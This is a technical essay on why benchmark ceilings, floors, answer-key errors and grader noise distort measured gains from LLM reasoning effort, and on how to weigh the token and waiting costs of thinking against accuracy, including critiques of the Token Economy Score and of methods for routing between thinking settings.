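Thinking can't raise a score by more than the gap between the baseline and 100%. On AIME 2026, raising the effort level added almost 17 points to Inkling's score but only 3 to GPT-5.6 Sol's, which started at 96.7% and could gain at most 3.3. A small gain over a strong baseline may mean that thinking did little, or that the benchmark had little room to show more.

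### One improvement at four baselines

Log-odds allow a fairer comparison between baselines than percentage points do. If a model solves a task with probability p, its odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Suppose thinking adds 1.5 to the log-odds on every task:

ln(p(on)/(1 − p(on))) = ln(p(off)/(1 − p(off))) + 1.5.

Adding 1.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5. At a baseline of 50%, the odds go from 1 to 4.5, which is a success rate of 82%. At 95%, they go from 19 to 85, which is 98.8%.

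| Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain | Tasks that differ between two runs | Tasks needed for 20 differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 6 points | 10% | 200 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points | 50% | 40 |
| 95% | 98.8% | 3.8 points | 6% | 330 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 points | 1.2% | 1,640 |

The last two columns assume one run per setting and the same chance of success on every task. Under these assumptions, tasks solved only with thinking outnumber tasks solved only without it by 4.5 to 1 at every baseline, but fewer tasks differ between the settings when the baseline is close to 0% or 100%. With 20 differing tasks at that ratio, the McNemar test has about an 86% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. Getting 20 differing tasks takes a benchmark of about 40 tasks at a 50% baseline and about 330 at a 95% baseline.

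On a benchmark of 50 tasks, the increase from 95% to 98.8% is about two tasks. If the model solves 45 of the 50 with thinking off, it can gain at most five with thinking on. Even if it gains all five and loses none, the p-value is 0.06, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

Thinking raised Qwen3-235B's published scores from 35.3% to 70.7% on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench and from 91.2% to 98.0% on MATH-500. The programming gain is five times as large in points, but the two gains are nearly equal in log-odds, at 1.49 and 1.55. The model's 8-point gain on GPQA Diamond, from a baseline of 62.9%, is slightly larger in points than the MATH-500 gain but is only 0.37 in log-odds. The planning results also suggest that thinking doesn't add the same amount to every task, but assuming a constant shift is useful for estimating what a ceiling alone would do to the scores.

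### Tasks that are too hard

The first row of the table shows the same problem at the low end of the scale, where it is called a floor effect. A model that goes from 2% to 8% has improved its odds of a correct answer about as much as one that goes from 50% to 82%, but a reader could easily dismiss a gain of six points. Guessing makes the gain look even smaller. On four-option questions, a model that knows 2% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 26.5%, and one that knows 8% scores about 31%.

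A benchmark may be unable to show much of a gain even when the average baseline score is near 50%. If a model solves half of the tasks 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its baseline is 50%. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds of every task raises the average only to about 52%, because the easy tasks are already near 100% and the hard ones rise only to about 4%. Results on Apple's puzzles were similar, with large gains at medium sizes and almost none at the smallest and largest.

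### Errors in the answer key

A benchmark's true ceiling is below 100% if some of its reference answers are wrong. If 5% are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such errors can matter. The task is to pick a word's meaning in a given sentence from a list of dictionary senses. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", for example, the old answer key took "study" to mean the activity of investigating, but three professional lexicographers read the surrounding text and independently chose the written report.

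The researchers scored the same GPT-5.5 answers to 4,861 items against three successive answer keys. The score was 85.4% with the original key, 91.8% with a 2022 revision, and 95.6% with the researchers' own corrections. Correcting the key therefore added 10 points, while raising GPT-5.5's effort from low to xhigh added 0.6 points, from 95.0% to 95.6% on the corrected key.

The corrections could favour GPT-5.5, because the lexicographers reviewed only the 363 items on which most of its variants gave a different answer from the 2022 key. But the lexicographers didn't see which answer came from which source, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the items were selected, gained 3.3 points from the final correction, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5.

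Even with the corrected key, the highest achievable score is uncertain. Only two of the three lexicographers agreed on the sense for 183 of the items the researchers kept. Those items make up 3.8% of the benchmark, which is close to GPT-5.5's total error rate of 4.4% at xhigh. When Philippov and colleagues merged senses with only fine differences, GPT-5.5's score rose to 98.7%.

Which model gains more from extra effort can depend on where we put the ceiling. GPT-5 Nano, a much weaker model than GPT-5.5, rose from 77.0% at low effort to 84.3% at high. If the ceiling is 100%, its gain in log-odds is 0.47 and GPT-5.5's is 0.13, so effort helped GPT-5 Nano more. If the ceiling is 96%, and we measure each score as a share of that, the gains are 0.58 and 0.92, so effort helped GPT-5.5 more. We can't tell from these data which ceiling is right.

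Claude Sonnet 5 scored 92.2% at low effort and 91.8% at xhigh. A ceiling can't explain the lack of improvement, because GPT-5.5's score shows that at least three more points were possible. Choosing a word's sense probably takes few dependent steps, so extra thinking adds little.

### A benchmark that lost its grip on stronger models

SimBench, from *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026), shows how a benchmark can reveal a difference between conditions for one model but not for another. It has 47 planning tasks for invented users whose needs conflict, such as a work deadline and a family commitment. Shah varied the description of the user in the prompt rather than the thinking setting, but a high baseline score leaves little room for improvement in either case.

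Shah compared one standard format with five alternatives, including no description and the standard format plus worked examples of the user's past decisions. A language model graded each plan from 0 to 1. For every comparison, Shah calculated the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time, and treated any smaller result as unresolved.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
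|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the standard format | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |
| Tasks with a perfect score | 2 of 47 | 8 of 47 | 35 of 47 |
| Gain from worked examples | 0.094 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Smallest detectable gain from examples | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Comparisons resolved | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

An earlier version of the study reported that worked examples help in general. After correcting the evaluation software, Shah concluded that they help only a model with room to improve.

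Limited headroom may be only part of the explanation. If we treat the scores as success rates, the examples raised Llama's log-odds by about 0.5. The same rise would have given GPT-4o about 6 points and Claude about 2, but both gained less. The examples may have been less useful to stronger models, which can already apply a rule without seeing it applied. The evidence for this is weak, because 6 points is just inside the 95% interval for GPT-4o, and Claude's small threshold comes from data in which most tasks tied at a perfect score.

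The grader could also have created part of the ceiling. A second model graded a sample of the Llama and GPT-4o plans 0.184 lower on average, though it ranked the formats in the same order. If it had graded Claude's plans lower by the same amount, many of the 35 perfect scores might have disappeared.

### A possible missing setting

The thinking setting can also determine how strong the baseline is in a study that isn't about thinking. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models plan better with help from other programs. In its system, the model translates a written task into PDDL, several agents (further calls to the model with their own instructions) repair mistakes in the translation, and a classical planner finds the plan. The baseline is the same model answering on its own. Each figure below is the average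 success rate over three runs of 50 problems.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with agents | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics, disguised | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
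| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

The first four tasks come from PlanBench and the last three from Google's Natural Plan. On PlanBench, the agents appear to help GPT-5.4 greatly. Gemini gets no apparent benefit, but it could have gained at most 3 points on Mystery Blocksworld, or one or two problems out of 50, so we can't tell from its result whether the agents would help it on problems it fails.

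It is less clear why GPT-5.4 did so badly alone, but it may not have been thinking. La Malfa and colleagues don't state an effort level for either model. The default is "none" for GPT-5.4 and, according to Google, "high" for Gemini 3 Flash. If the researchers didn't set the level in their requests, only Gemini was thinking. The agents' 67-point gain on Mystery Blocksworld would then be over a baseline without thinking, and might largely vanish if GPT-5.4 thought before answering.

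The PlanBench results for GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller model, fit this explanation. GPT-5 mini thinks at medium effort by default, and it averaged 76.6% alone on the four PlanBench tasks, compared with 27.8% for GPT-5.4. The newer, larger model would be unlikely to score so much lower if both were thinking. On meeting planning, however, GPT-5 mini scored 24%, far below GPT-5.4's 85.3%, and a difference in thinking doesn't explain that gap.

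The default is also imperfect evidence of what happened in the runs. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum describes requests in which GPT-5.4 reasoned despite the "none" setting, used up its token limit and returned an empty answer. Empty answers could lower a baseline score too. The missing setting is only a plausible explanation until someone reports the requests in the researchers' code and the thinking-token counts from the runs, which would show which explanation is right.

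La Malfa and colleagues call Natural Plan saturated, but GPT-5.4 scores only 5.3% on trip planning. They inspected the answers and found that the reference plans count a travel day as a day in both cities, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini counted it only in the departure city. A trip with five days in Rome and three in Paris therefore lasts seven days under the first convention and eight under the second. A model that reasons flawlessly with the wrong convention will still fail, so thinking may be unable to gain most of the 95 points above GPT-5.4's score. However, Gemini's 98.4% shows that a model can match the reference plans.

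Grading added more noise. GPT-5 mini judged whether each plan matched the reference. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate on a task varied by 6.8 points on average and by 12 points on meeting planning. On most of these tasks, this variation is larger than Gemini's room for improvement.

### Where the major benchmarks stand

The best models have little room to improve on most of the tests that made thinking well known. Vals AI, a company that runs its own model tests, has stopped running AIME and GPQA Diamond on new models because both are saturated. Its *AIME* page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first, at 98.1% in April 2026. Its *GPQA Diamond* page lists the same model at 95.5% as of September, with GPT-5.6 Sol a quarter of a point behind, which is half a question on a test of 198. The benchmark directory LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that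 5% to 10% of GPQA's questions are invalid, which would put the practical ceiling at about 95%.

Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, came close to the maximum within about a year. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in the hardest tier. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a corrected version of that tier in 2026. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September.

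Some of the apparent room for improvement on the original FrontierMath was unattainable because the problems contained errors. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* summarises Epoch AI's review, which raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. If all those errors had made the reference answers wrong, a perfect model would have scored about 58% on the old version, though many were probably less serious.

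Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, has the most room for improvement of the four benchmarks. The tracker AI Stats lists a best score of 64.7% with tools as of June 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2, also with tools.

These scores are for the strongest models, mostly with plenty of thinking. A benchmark that can no longer rank such models may still measure the effect of turning thinking on. On AIME 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose 82 points from "none" to "low", which left almost no room to measure differences between its upper thinking levels.

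### Ways to restore the missing room

Harder tasks leave more room for thinking to raise the score. On the competition planning tasks, for example, even Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 245 of 360. But weaker models may score near the minimum on harder tasks, and the way a tester selects the tasks can create a false gain. Suppose a model solves each of 100 tasks half the time, with thinking on or off. A tester runs it with thinking off, keeps the 50 or so tasks that it failed, and runs those with thinking on. The model will solve about 25 of them, but this apparent rise from 0% to 50% is regression to the mean, not an effect of thinking. Shah found a correlation of 0.48 between a task's headroom and the benefit of worked examples when both were calculated from the same baseline scores, but only 0.24 when headroom was estimated from separate conditions. A tester should therefore choose hard tasks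 using a separate run or a different model.

Selecting the questions a model fails on a saturated benchmark also selects many of the faulty ones. If 5% of the answer key is wrong and the model gets 95% of the other questions right, more than half of its failures are on questions with wrong answers in the key. In the word-sense study, 267 of the 363 suspicious items were relabeled or removed after the lexicographers reviewed them.

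Reporting error rates or log-odds needs no new tasks. A 3.8-point rise from 95% to 98.8% removes three-quarters of the errors, which matters to someone who has to find and fix each one. On AIME 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 10 of 300 attempts at low effort and 1 of 300 at xhigh. Changing the unit adds no evidence, however. The 300 attempts cover only 30 problems, and if all ten failures were on the same problem, the tenfold improvement would depend on that one problem. Errors in the answer key also distort log-odds most near the ceiling, as GPT-5.5's word-sense scores show.

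Testers can also count a task as solved only if the model succeeds on all k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is pᵏ. With ten attempts per task, raising p from 95% to 98.8% raises the score from 60% to 89%. When scores are near zero, testers can use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Raising p from 2% to 8% raises pass@10 from 18% to 57%. In both cases the statistical power comes from the extra attempts, and the choice of measure only makes the difference easier to see.

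Repeated attempts also distinguish a model that is unreliable from one that can't do the task. If a model always solves 95% of the tasks and never solves the rest, requiring ten successes on each task leaves its score at 95%. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 was instead unreliable on the four hardest AIME problems in its sample. The model averaged 69% on them but solved each one at least once in four tries. Its pass@4 score on those problems would have been 100%, so that metric couldn't show whether more thinking made the model more reliable.

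Difficulty curves are the most informative remedy where the task allows them. The tester runs the model with thinking on and off on tasks of increasing size, then compares the sizes at which accuracy falls to, say, 50%. For example, in a puzzle where one wrong move ruins the solution, a model might get each move right 99% of the time with thinking off and 99.5% with thinking on.

| Moves in the solution | Thinking off | Thinking on |
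|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 98% |
| 69 | 50% | 71% |
| 138 | 25% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% |

A benchmark of 5-move puzzles would show almost no effect from thinking, and neither would one of 1,000-move puzzles. The full curve shows that thinking doubles the solution length at which the model succeeds half the time, from 69 moves to 138. That figure doesn't depend on how many puzzles of each size the tester included, provided the sizes cover the range over which scores drop.

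Real curves are less regular, because the error rate per move can change with size and long answers can reach the token limit. Many tasks, such as software repairs and science questions, also have no natural size. Testers can group these tasks by an outside measure of difficulty, such as the time a skilled person needs, and compare the settings within each group. Each group then needs enough tasks, and Epoch AI's hardest AIME group had only four.

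## What does thinking cost, and when is it worth paying for?

Vendors charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher price for the tokens it writes, usually including its thinking, so the price of one request is

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × (thinking tokens + answer tokens).

The user also waits longer, because the model has to finish thinking before it starts the answer. Thinking tokens make up most of the bill on short questions, while agents also run up large charges for input tokens.

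### Prices at each effort level

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Simon Willison's *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* gives the cost of one small job, writing code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, at each of Astra's effort levels.

| Effort | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| low | 1,906 | 9.55 cents |
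| medium | 2,560 | 12.82 cents |
| high | 3,671 | 18.37 cents |
| xhigh | 6,766 | 33.85 cents |
| max | 12,638 | 63.21 cents |

The prompt is 16 tokens long, so it costs almost nothing. The output tokens include both the thinking and the code for the drawing. Each level has only one drawing, so another run could give quite different steps.

Willison (2026), in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, thought Astra's pelican drawing at low effort was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's at any level. Sol used 16,180 output tokens at max effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Sol's price a few days later as $20 per million output tokens. At that price, the drawing would cost 32 cents, more than three times as much as Astra's at low effort. This is one person's opinion of a few drawings, but it shows that the choice of model can also raise the cost of an answer.

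Waiting time also rises with effort. In a later test of Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen by Willison (2026), a drawing took 19 seconds and cost 3.99 cents at high effort, compared with 2 minutes 36 seconds and 23.61 cents at xhigh.

The testing company Artificial Analysis has broader figures. Its Intelligence Index combines ten tests, including agent tasks, science questions and factual recall. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* gives the score, average cost and average time per task at each level:

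| Effort | Astra: score | Cost | Time | Sonnet 5: score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 46 | $0.82 | 97 s | 24 | $0.51 | 150 s |
| medium | 50 | $1.54 | 212 s | 28 | $1.00 | 260 s |
| high | 51 | $1.73 | 243 s | 32 | $1.79 | 415 s |
| xhigh | 52 | $2.31 | 328 s | 34 | $2.87 | 591 s |
| max | 53 | $3.26 | 525 s | 38 | $5.09 | 862 s |

Raising Astra's effort from low to medium adds four points to its score for $0.72 per task, and going from medium to max adds only three more for $1.72. Sonnet 5's score keeps rising up to max effort, but Astra at low effort scores eight points higher than Sonnet 5 at max and costs less than a sixth as much. Astra's output tokens are five times as expensive, but it costs less per task because it writes far fewer of them.

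### The cost of one more correct answer

To decide whether thinking is worth its price, we can divide the extra cost per task by the gain in the success rate:

cost per additional correct answer = (cost on − cost off) / (success rate on − success rate off).

Suppose output costs $10 per million tokens, and a model writes 800 tokens per task with thinking off and 8,000 with it on. The output then costs $0.008 or $0.08 per task. The input costs the same either way, so thinking adds $0.072 per task, or $7.20 per hundred tasks. If thinking raises the success rate from 60% to 85%, that $7.20 buys 25 more correct answers at about $0.29 each, but if it raises the rate from 94% to 97%, it buys only three more, at $2.40 each.

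The average cost per correct answer is less useful for this decision because it mostly reflects tasks that the model would have solved without thinking. With thinking on, the average is $0.094 in the first case and $0.082 in the second, which makes thinking look like a better deal in the second case, where it achieves less.

The cost of an additional correct answer is hard to measure when the gain in accuracy is small. In Moon's test, explicitly requesting high effort cost about one cent more per call than leaving the setting out and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. That works out to $0.77 per additional correct answer, but the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −2.7 to +4.7 points. An additional correct answer would cost $0.22 at the top of that range, while at zero or below the extra spending would yield no additional correct answers.

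Thinking is worth paying for if avoiding an error is worth more than an additional correct answer costs, including the cost of waiting. In the example above, thinking adds 7,200 tokens, which take 90 seconds at 80 tokens per second. For a user who sits idle and values their time at $30 an hour, the wait costs $0.75, about ten times as much as the tokens. An additional correct answer then costs $3.29 in the first case and $27.40 in the second. If the job runs overnight, the original estimates of $0.29 and $2.40 are more accurate.

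*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) applies the same reasoning to hard questions from the MATH benchmark. It assigns a price to each error and each minute of waiting to find when reasoning models become the better choice. If waiting costs nothing, they are better once an error costs more than $0.20. If waiting costs up to $5 a minute, they are generally better when an error costs more than $10, and at $10 a minute the threshold rises to $100. The paper compares different models, most of them now old, so the exact thresholds won't hold today, but they illustrate how a modest charge for waiting can outweigh the token price.

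### Lenovo's Token Economy Score

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, propose a different measure, the Token Economy Score (TES):

TES = percentage points gained / (tokens with thinking ÷ tokens in the baseline).

The token count includes both thinking and the final answer. In the example above, thinking multiplies the token count by ten, so the score is 2.5 for the 25-point gain and 0.3 for the 3-point gain. Wani and colleagues call thinking highly efficient if the score is above 1, marginal between 0 and 1, and wasteful or harmful at 0 or below.

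The researchers analysed 151 runs across seven benchmarks, with each run testing one model configuration on one benchmark. They took most of the accuracy figures and token counts from Artificial Analysis and ran some open-weight models themselves. Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) had the highest average TES. Programming (LiveCodeBench) and instruction following (IFBench) also averaged above 1, while exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) had low averages. Humanity's Last Exam showed a small benefit. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, the baselines scored close to zero.

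This mostly agrees with the evidence that thinking helps more with chained steps than with recall. The result for instruction following is more surprising, because Senthil Kumar found that thinking slightly lowered Qwen3's scores on IFEval, a similar benchmark. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so thinking probably doesn't have one consistent effect on instruction following.

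Higher effort levels had lower scores in every comparison that Wani and colleagues list:

| Model | Benchmark | Step | Change in accuracy | TES before | TES after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | medium → xhigh | +2.3 points | 8.05 | 3.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | medium → xhigh | +1.5 | 1.33 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench | medium → xhigh | −0.5 | 3.27 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | high → xhigh | +0.3 | 1.15 | 0.68 |
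| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | high → xhigh | +1.3 | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | high → max | −1.7 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | high → max | +2.4 | 1.24 | 0.87 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 1.7 points, or about three of the 198 questions. Wani and colleagues suggest that overthinking caused the drop, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

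Thinking tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost across all runs with thinking on. The share rose with effort. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, it was 76.7% at high effort and 85.5% at xhigh. Each task in these benchmarks is a single question with a single answer, so the median doesn't apply to agents whose costs include rereading a long history.

### What the score gets wrong

The researchers acknowledge that the break-even point of 1 is a convention, but moving it would not fix a further problem, which is that TES does not measure the cost of an additional correct answer. A gain of five points for five times the tokens has a TES of 1 whatever the baseline. If the baseline is 100 tokens per question, thinking adds 400, and at $10 per million tokens an additional correct answer costs $0.08. If the baseline is 4,000 tokens, thinking adds 16,000, and an additional correct answer costs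 $3.20.

The formula also gives odd results at the extremes. If thinking gains half a point with no extra tokens, its TES is only 0.5, which counts as marginal. If thinking loses five points, its TES is −2.5 when it doubles the tokens and −0.5 when it multiplies them by ten, so using more tokens for the same loss gives a better score.

TES can also support opposite choices depending on the baseline, as the last row of the table shows. Moving DeepSeek V4 Pro from high to max on Humanity's Last Exam lowered its TES from 1.24 (highly efficient) to 0.87 (marginal). But when Wani and colleagues scored the step from high to max alone, its TES was 1.53, which is highly efficient.

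The researchers note that a high baseline also limits the possible TES. This exaggerates the contrast between task types, but the contrast would probably exist without it. It is still large when measured in log-odds, which allow for the ceiling on scores. In the Qwen team's own results for Qwen3-235B, thinking added 2.6 to the log-odds on AIME 2025 and only 0.4 on the exam questions of MMLU-Redux.

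The baselines differ between model families. Some Qwen models let users turn thinking on or off, so the researchers could compare the same weights with and without it. For other families, they paired a vendor's reasoning and non-reasoning models, which may differ in more than thinking. Gemini had no non-reasoning version, so they compared it with the best non-reasoning model from any vendor on each benchmark. Gemini's TES therefore partly measures how good Gemini is, and it can't show what thinking contributed, though it may help someone choosing between those two models.

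Wani and colleagues also compared the price of cloud services with the cost of running open-weight models on a server with eight NVIDIA B300 processors. The cloud cost between 2 and 26 times as much per token. All three researchers work for Lenovo, which sells such servers, and their calculation assumes the server is in constant use for five years, though an idle one costs nearly as much to own. At the study's prices, the server would break even at about 4% use for Qwen3.5-397B and about 50% for Gemma 4 31B. A company with a steady flow of work could save a lot, but one that uses the server only during office hours might lose money on the cheaper models.

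### When the model with the lower price costs more

A model with a lower price per token can cost more to run. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 12 tasks. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more. In an earlier version of the study, with nine tasks and no agents, the figure was 22%.

On one competition problem in the earlier version, for example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both found the solution and gave answers of about the same length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Gemini's answer cost 3.7 cents and GPT-5.2's cost 1.4, even though Gemini's output price was $3 per million tokens and GPT-5.2's was $14. When Chen and colleagues recalculated all the costs without charging for thinking tokens, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8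 out of 28 pairs.

Differences in thinking settings explain some of the reversals. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 at high effort, GPT-5 Mini at medium and Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking off. In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash, with thinking on, cost 28 times as much as Haiku on MMLU-Pro. But Gemini also cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2 on the same benchmark, with thinking on for both. The study doesn't compare cost with accuracy, so a more expensive model may still have been better value.

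The cost of running the same model on the same question varies from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash six times on each of 60 AIME problems. On average, the longest run of a problem used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest, and in the worst case, with GPT-5 Mini, 9.7 times as many. Prompt length barely helped predict the cost of a question, but looking up the costs of similar questions reduced the average prediction error by 23%.

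This matters most for someone who needs a firm limit on the cost or time of a single request. Random variation largely averages out over many requests, so a typical variation of 29% between runs of one question shrinks to about 3% for the average of a hundred questions. A trial run on a sample of real tasks will therefore predict a monthly bill much better than a price list.

Models already differed widely in token use in 2025. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that open-weight models typically used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on trivial questions such as the capital of Australia. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was among the models that used the fewest tokens, so open weights were not the cause. On one competition problem, it averaged 268 reasoning tokens, compared with 3,104 for DeepSeek-R1. gpt-oss-120b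 wrote in clipped phrases and checked its result fewer times.

Token counts have to be read alongside accuracy, but dividing accuracy by tokens can mislead. OckBench, a benchmark that Wani and colleagues discuss, measures accuracy per token. By that measure, a model that solves 60% of tasks with 800 tokens scores about seven times as high as one that solves 85% with 8,000, even if each extra correct answer is worth far more than the $0.29 it costs.

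### Choosing the setting for each question

Users can turn thinking on for some tasks and off for others. Suppose again that thinking raises the success rate from 60% to 85%, and that the model solves 25 more tasks in every hundred with thinking and fails none that it would have solved without it. It is hard to know in advance which 25 tasks those are, but a perfect selector would turn thinking on only for them. Average use would fall from 8,000 tokens per task to 2,600, with the same 85% success rate.

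Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRBench*, compared three ways of choosing on six models and five benchmarks:

- With prompting, the instructions tell the model to judge the difficulty of the problem and think a little or a lot accordingly.
- With routing, a short first call classifies the problem, and the software then picks a setting. In the basic version, the model itself makes this judgment with thinking off.
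- With speculative switching, the model first answers with thinking off. If the answer shows signs of uncertainty, the software discards it and starts again with thinking on.

The signs of uncertainty can be phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", or they can come from the model's probabilities for each token. Ning and colleagues measured the latter with normalised entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k,

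where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k = 20 most likely next tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. H is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 1 if all 20 are equally likely. For the Qwen models, the software switched thinking on if H exceeded 0.10 for at least three tokens, or for more than 5% of the answer.

The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B without any extra training:

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Average tokens |
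|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 85.0% | 70.0% | 54.5% | 21.6% | 16,400 |
| Never think | 86.8% | 53.3% | 53.0% | 35.9% | 5,500 |
| Prompting | 85.4% | 80.0% | 63.1% | 29.9% | 12,400 |
| Routing | 85.8% | 73.3% | 52.0% | 29.9% | 14,300 |
| Switching on entropy | 84.8% | 63.3% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 21,200 |

(The average number of tokens also covers Codeforces, a second programming benchmark.)

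Ning and colleagues conclude that prompting improves accuracy and uses fewer tokens, that routing uses somewhat fewer tokens at about the same accuracy, and that speculative switching improves accuracy but uses more tokens. The scores for always thinking are suspiciously low, which may make the prompting result look better than it is. On LiveCodeBench, the model did worse with thinking on than off, and it may often have reached the 32,768-token response limit before it wrote a program. When the researchers capped the thinking alone at 16,384 tokens, the score doubled to 43.7% with about the same average number of tokens. Some of the apparent benefit of choosing a thinking setting may therefore come from leaving enough tokens for an answer.

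On LiveCodeBench, the entropy method used 20,800 tokens per problem, nearly the sum of the tokens used by never thinking (5,000) and always thinking (16,100), so it must have restarted with thinking on for almost every problem. Its accuracy should then have been close to the 21.6% for always thinking, but it was 43.1%. Something other than the thinking setting probably differed between the runs.

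Results for the other models are mixed. Compared with always thinking, prompting raised average accuracy by about 7 points for both DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.5, but lowered it by 5.2 points for Seed-OSS-36B and 3.5 points for gpt-oss-20B, so it doesn't reliably achieve both aims. For gpt-oss-20B, prompting also cut average token use from 19,700 to 4,000. At $10 per million tokens, always thinking would cost about $4.50 more for each additional correct answer, so whether prompting is the better choice for that model depends on how much an error would cost the user.

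Training the router saved far more tokens than the basic version did. Ning and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = 1 + 0.5 × share of tokens saved

for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, where the saving is relative to always thinking. A correct answer with half the usual tokens therefore earns 1.25. The trained router cut average use from 14,300 tokens to 5,000, and accuracy rose by half a point. On AIME, it used fewer tokens than never thinking did, probably because it could also choose to think under a small budget. The researchers trained only Qwen3.5-9B, so it isn't clear how well this would work for larger models.

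A router that sends questions to thinking based only on difficulty can still waste tokens, because the model may get the hardest questions wrong with or without thinking. The untrained router sent 93% of GPQA Diamond questions to thinking, which barely improved the score. Speculative switching can use too little thinking, because a model that is confident and wrong gives no signal to start again. Retrying after an answer fails an outside check avoids that problem, but only where such a check exists.

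## What can a comparison between thinking settings show?

GPT-5 solved ten times as many planning tasks as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five more tasks with thinking on than off, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 3 points on AIME 2026 between low and xhigh effort. These results measure different things, because the first compares two models, the second turns thinking on or off in one model, and the third changes how much effort a model uses. Two other designs compare separately trained versions of a model, or give both conditions the same number of tokens.

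| Design | What stays fixed | What else changes | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, thinking off and on | Weights and tasks | Prompt template, often the sampling settings and answer length | What switching thinking on does for users of that model |
| Separately trained partners (DeepSeek-V3 and R1) | Model family, often size | Training data and methods, usual length of answers | Which of the two models does better |
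| Older and newer models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) | Tasks | Almost everything about the model | Progress between releases, from all causes together |
| Effort sweep on one model | Weights and tasks | Tool use, number of steps, risk of reaching a limit | What more thinking adds for a model that already thinks |
| Equal token budgets | Tokens per attempt or in total | Number of attempts, how much reasoning is unfinished | The better way to spend that many tokens |

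### When the weights differ

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with their ordinary counterparts in seven families. It reports that the thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, and their counterparts in 3% to 15%. Training a model to think is evidently associated with more self-correction, but the comparison doesn't show how much would remain if a user turned thinking off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources, avoids this problem by comparing thinking settings within the same model. It tests three Claude models and Qwen3-32B, and leaves out OLMo 3.1 because its Think and Instruct versions have separate weights.

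The non-reasoning model in a comparison may itself have learned from a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an early version of R1, so the gap between V3 and R1 may understate what reasoning training adds.

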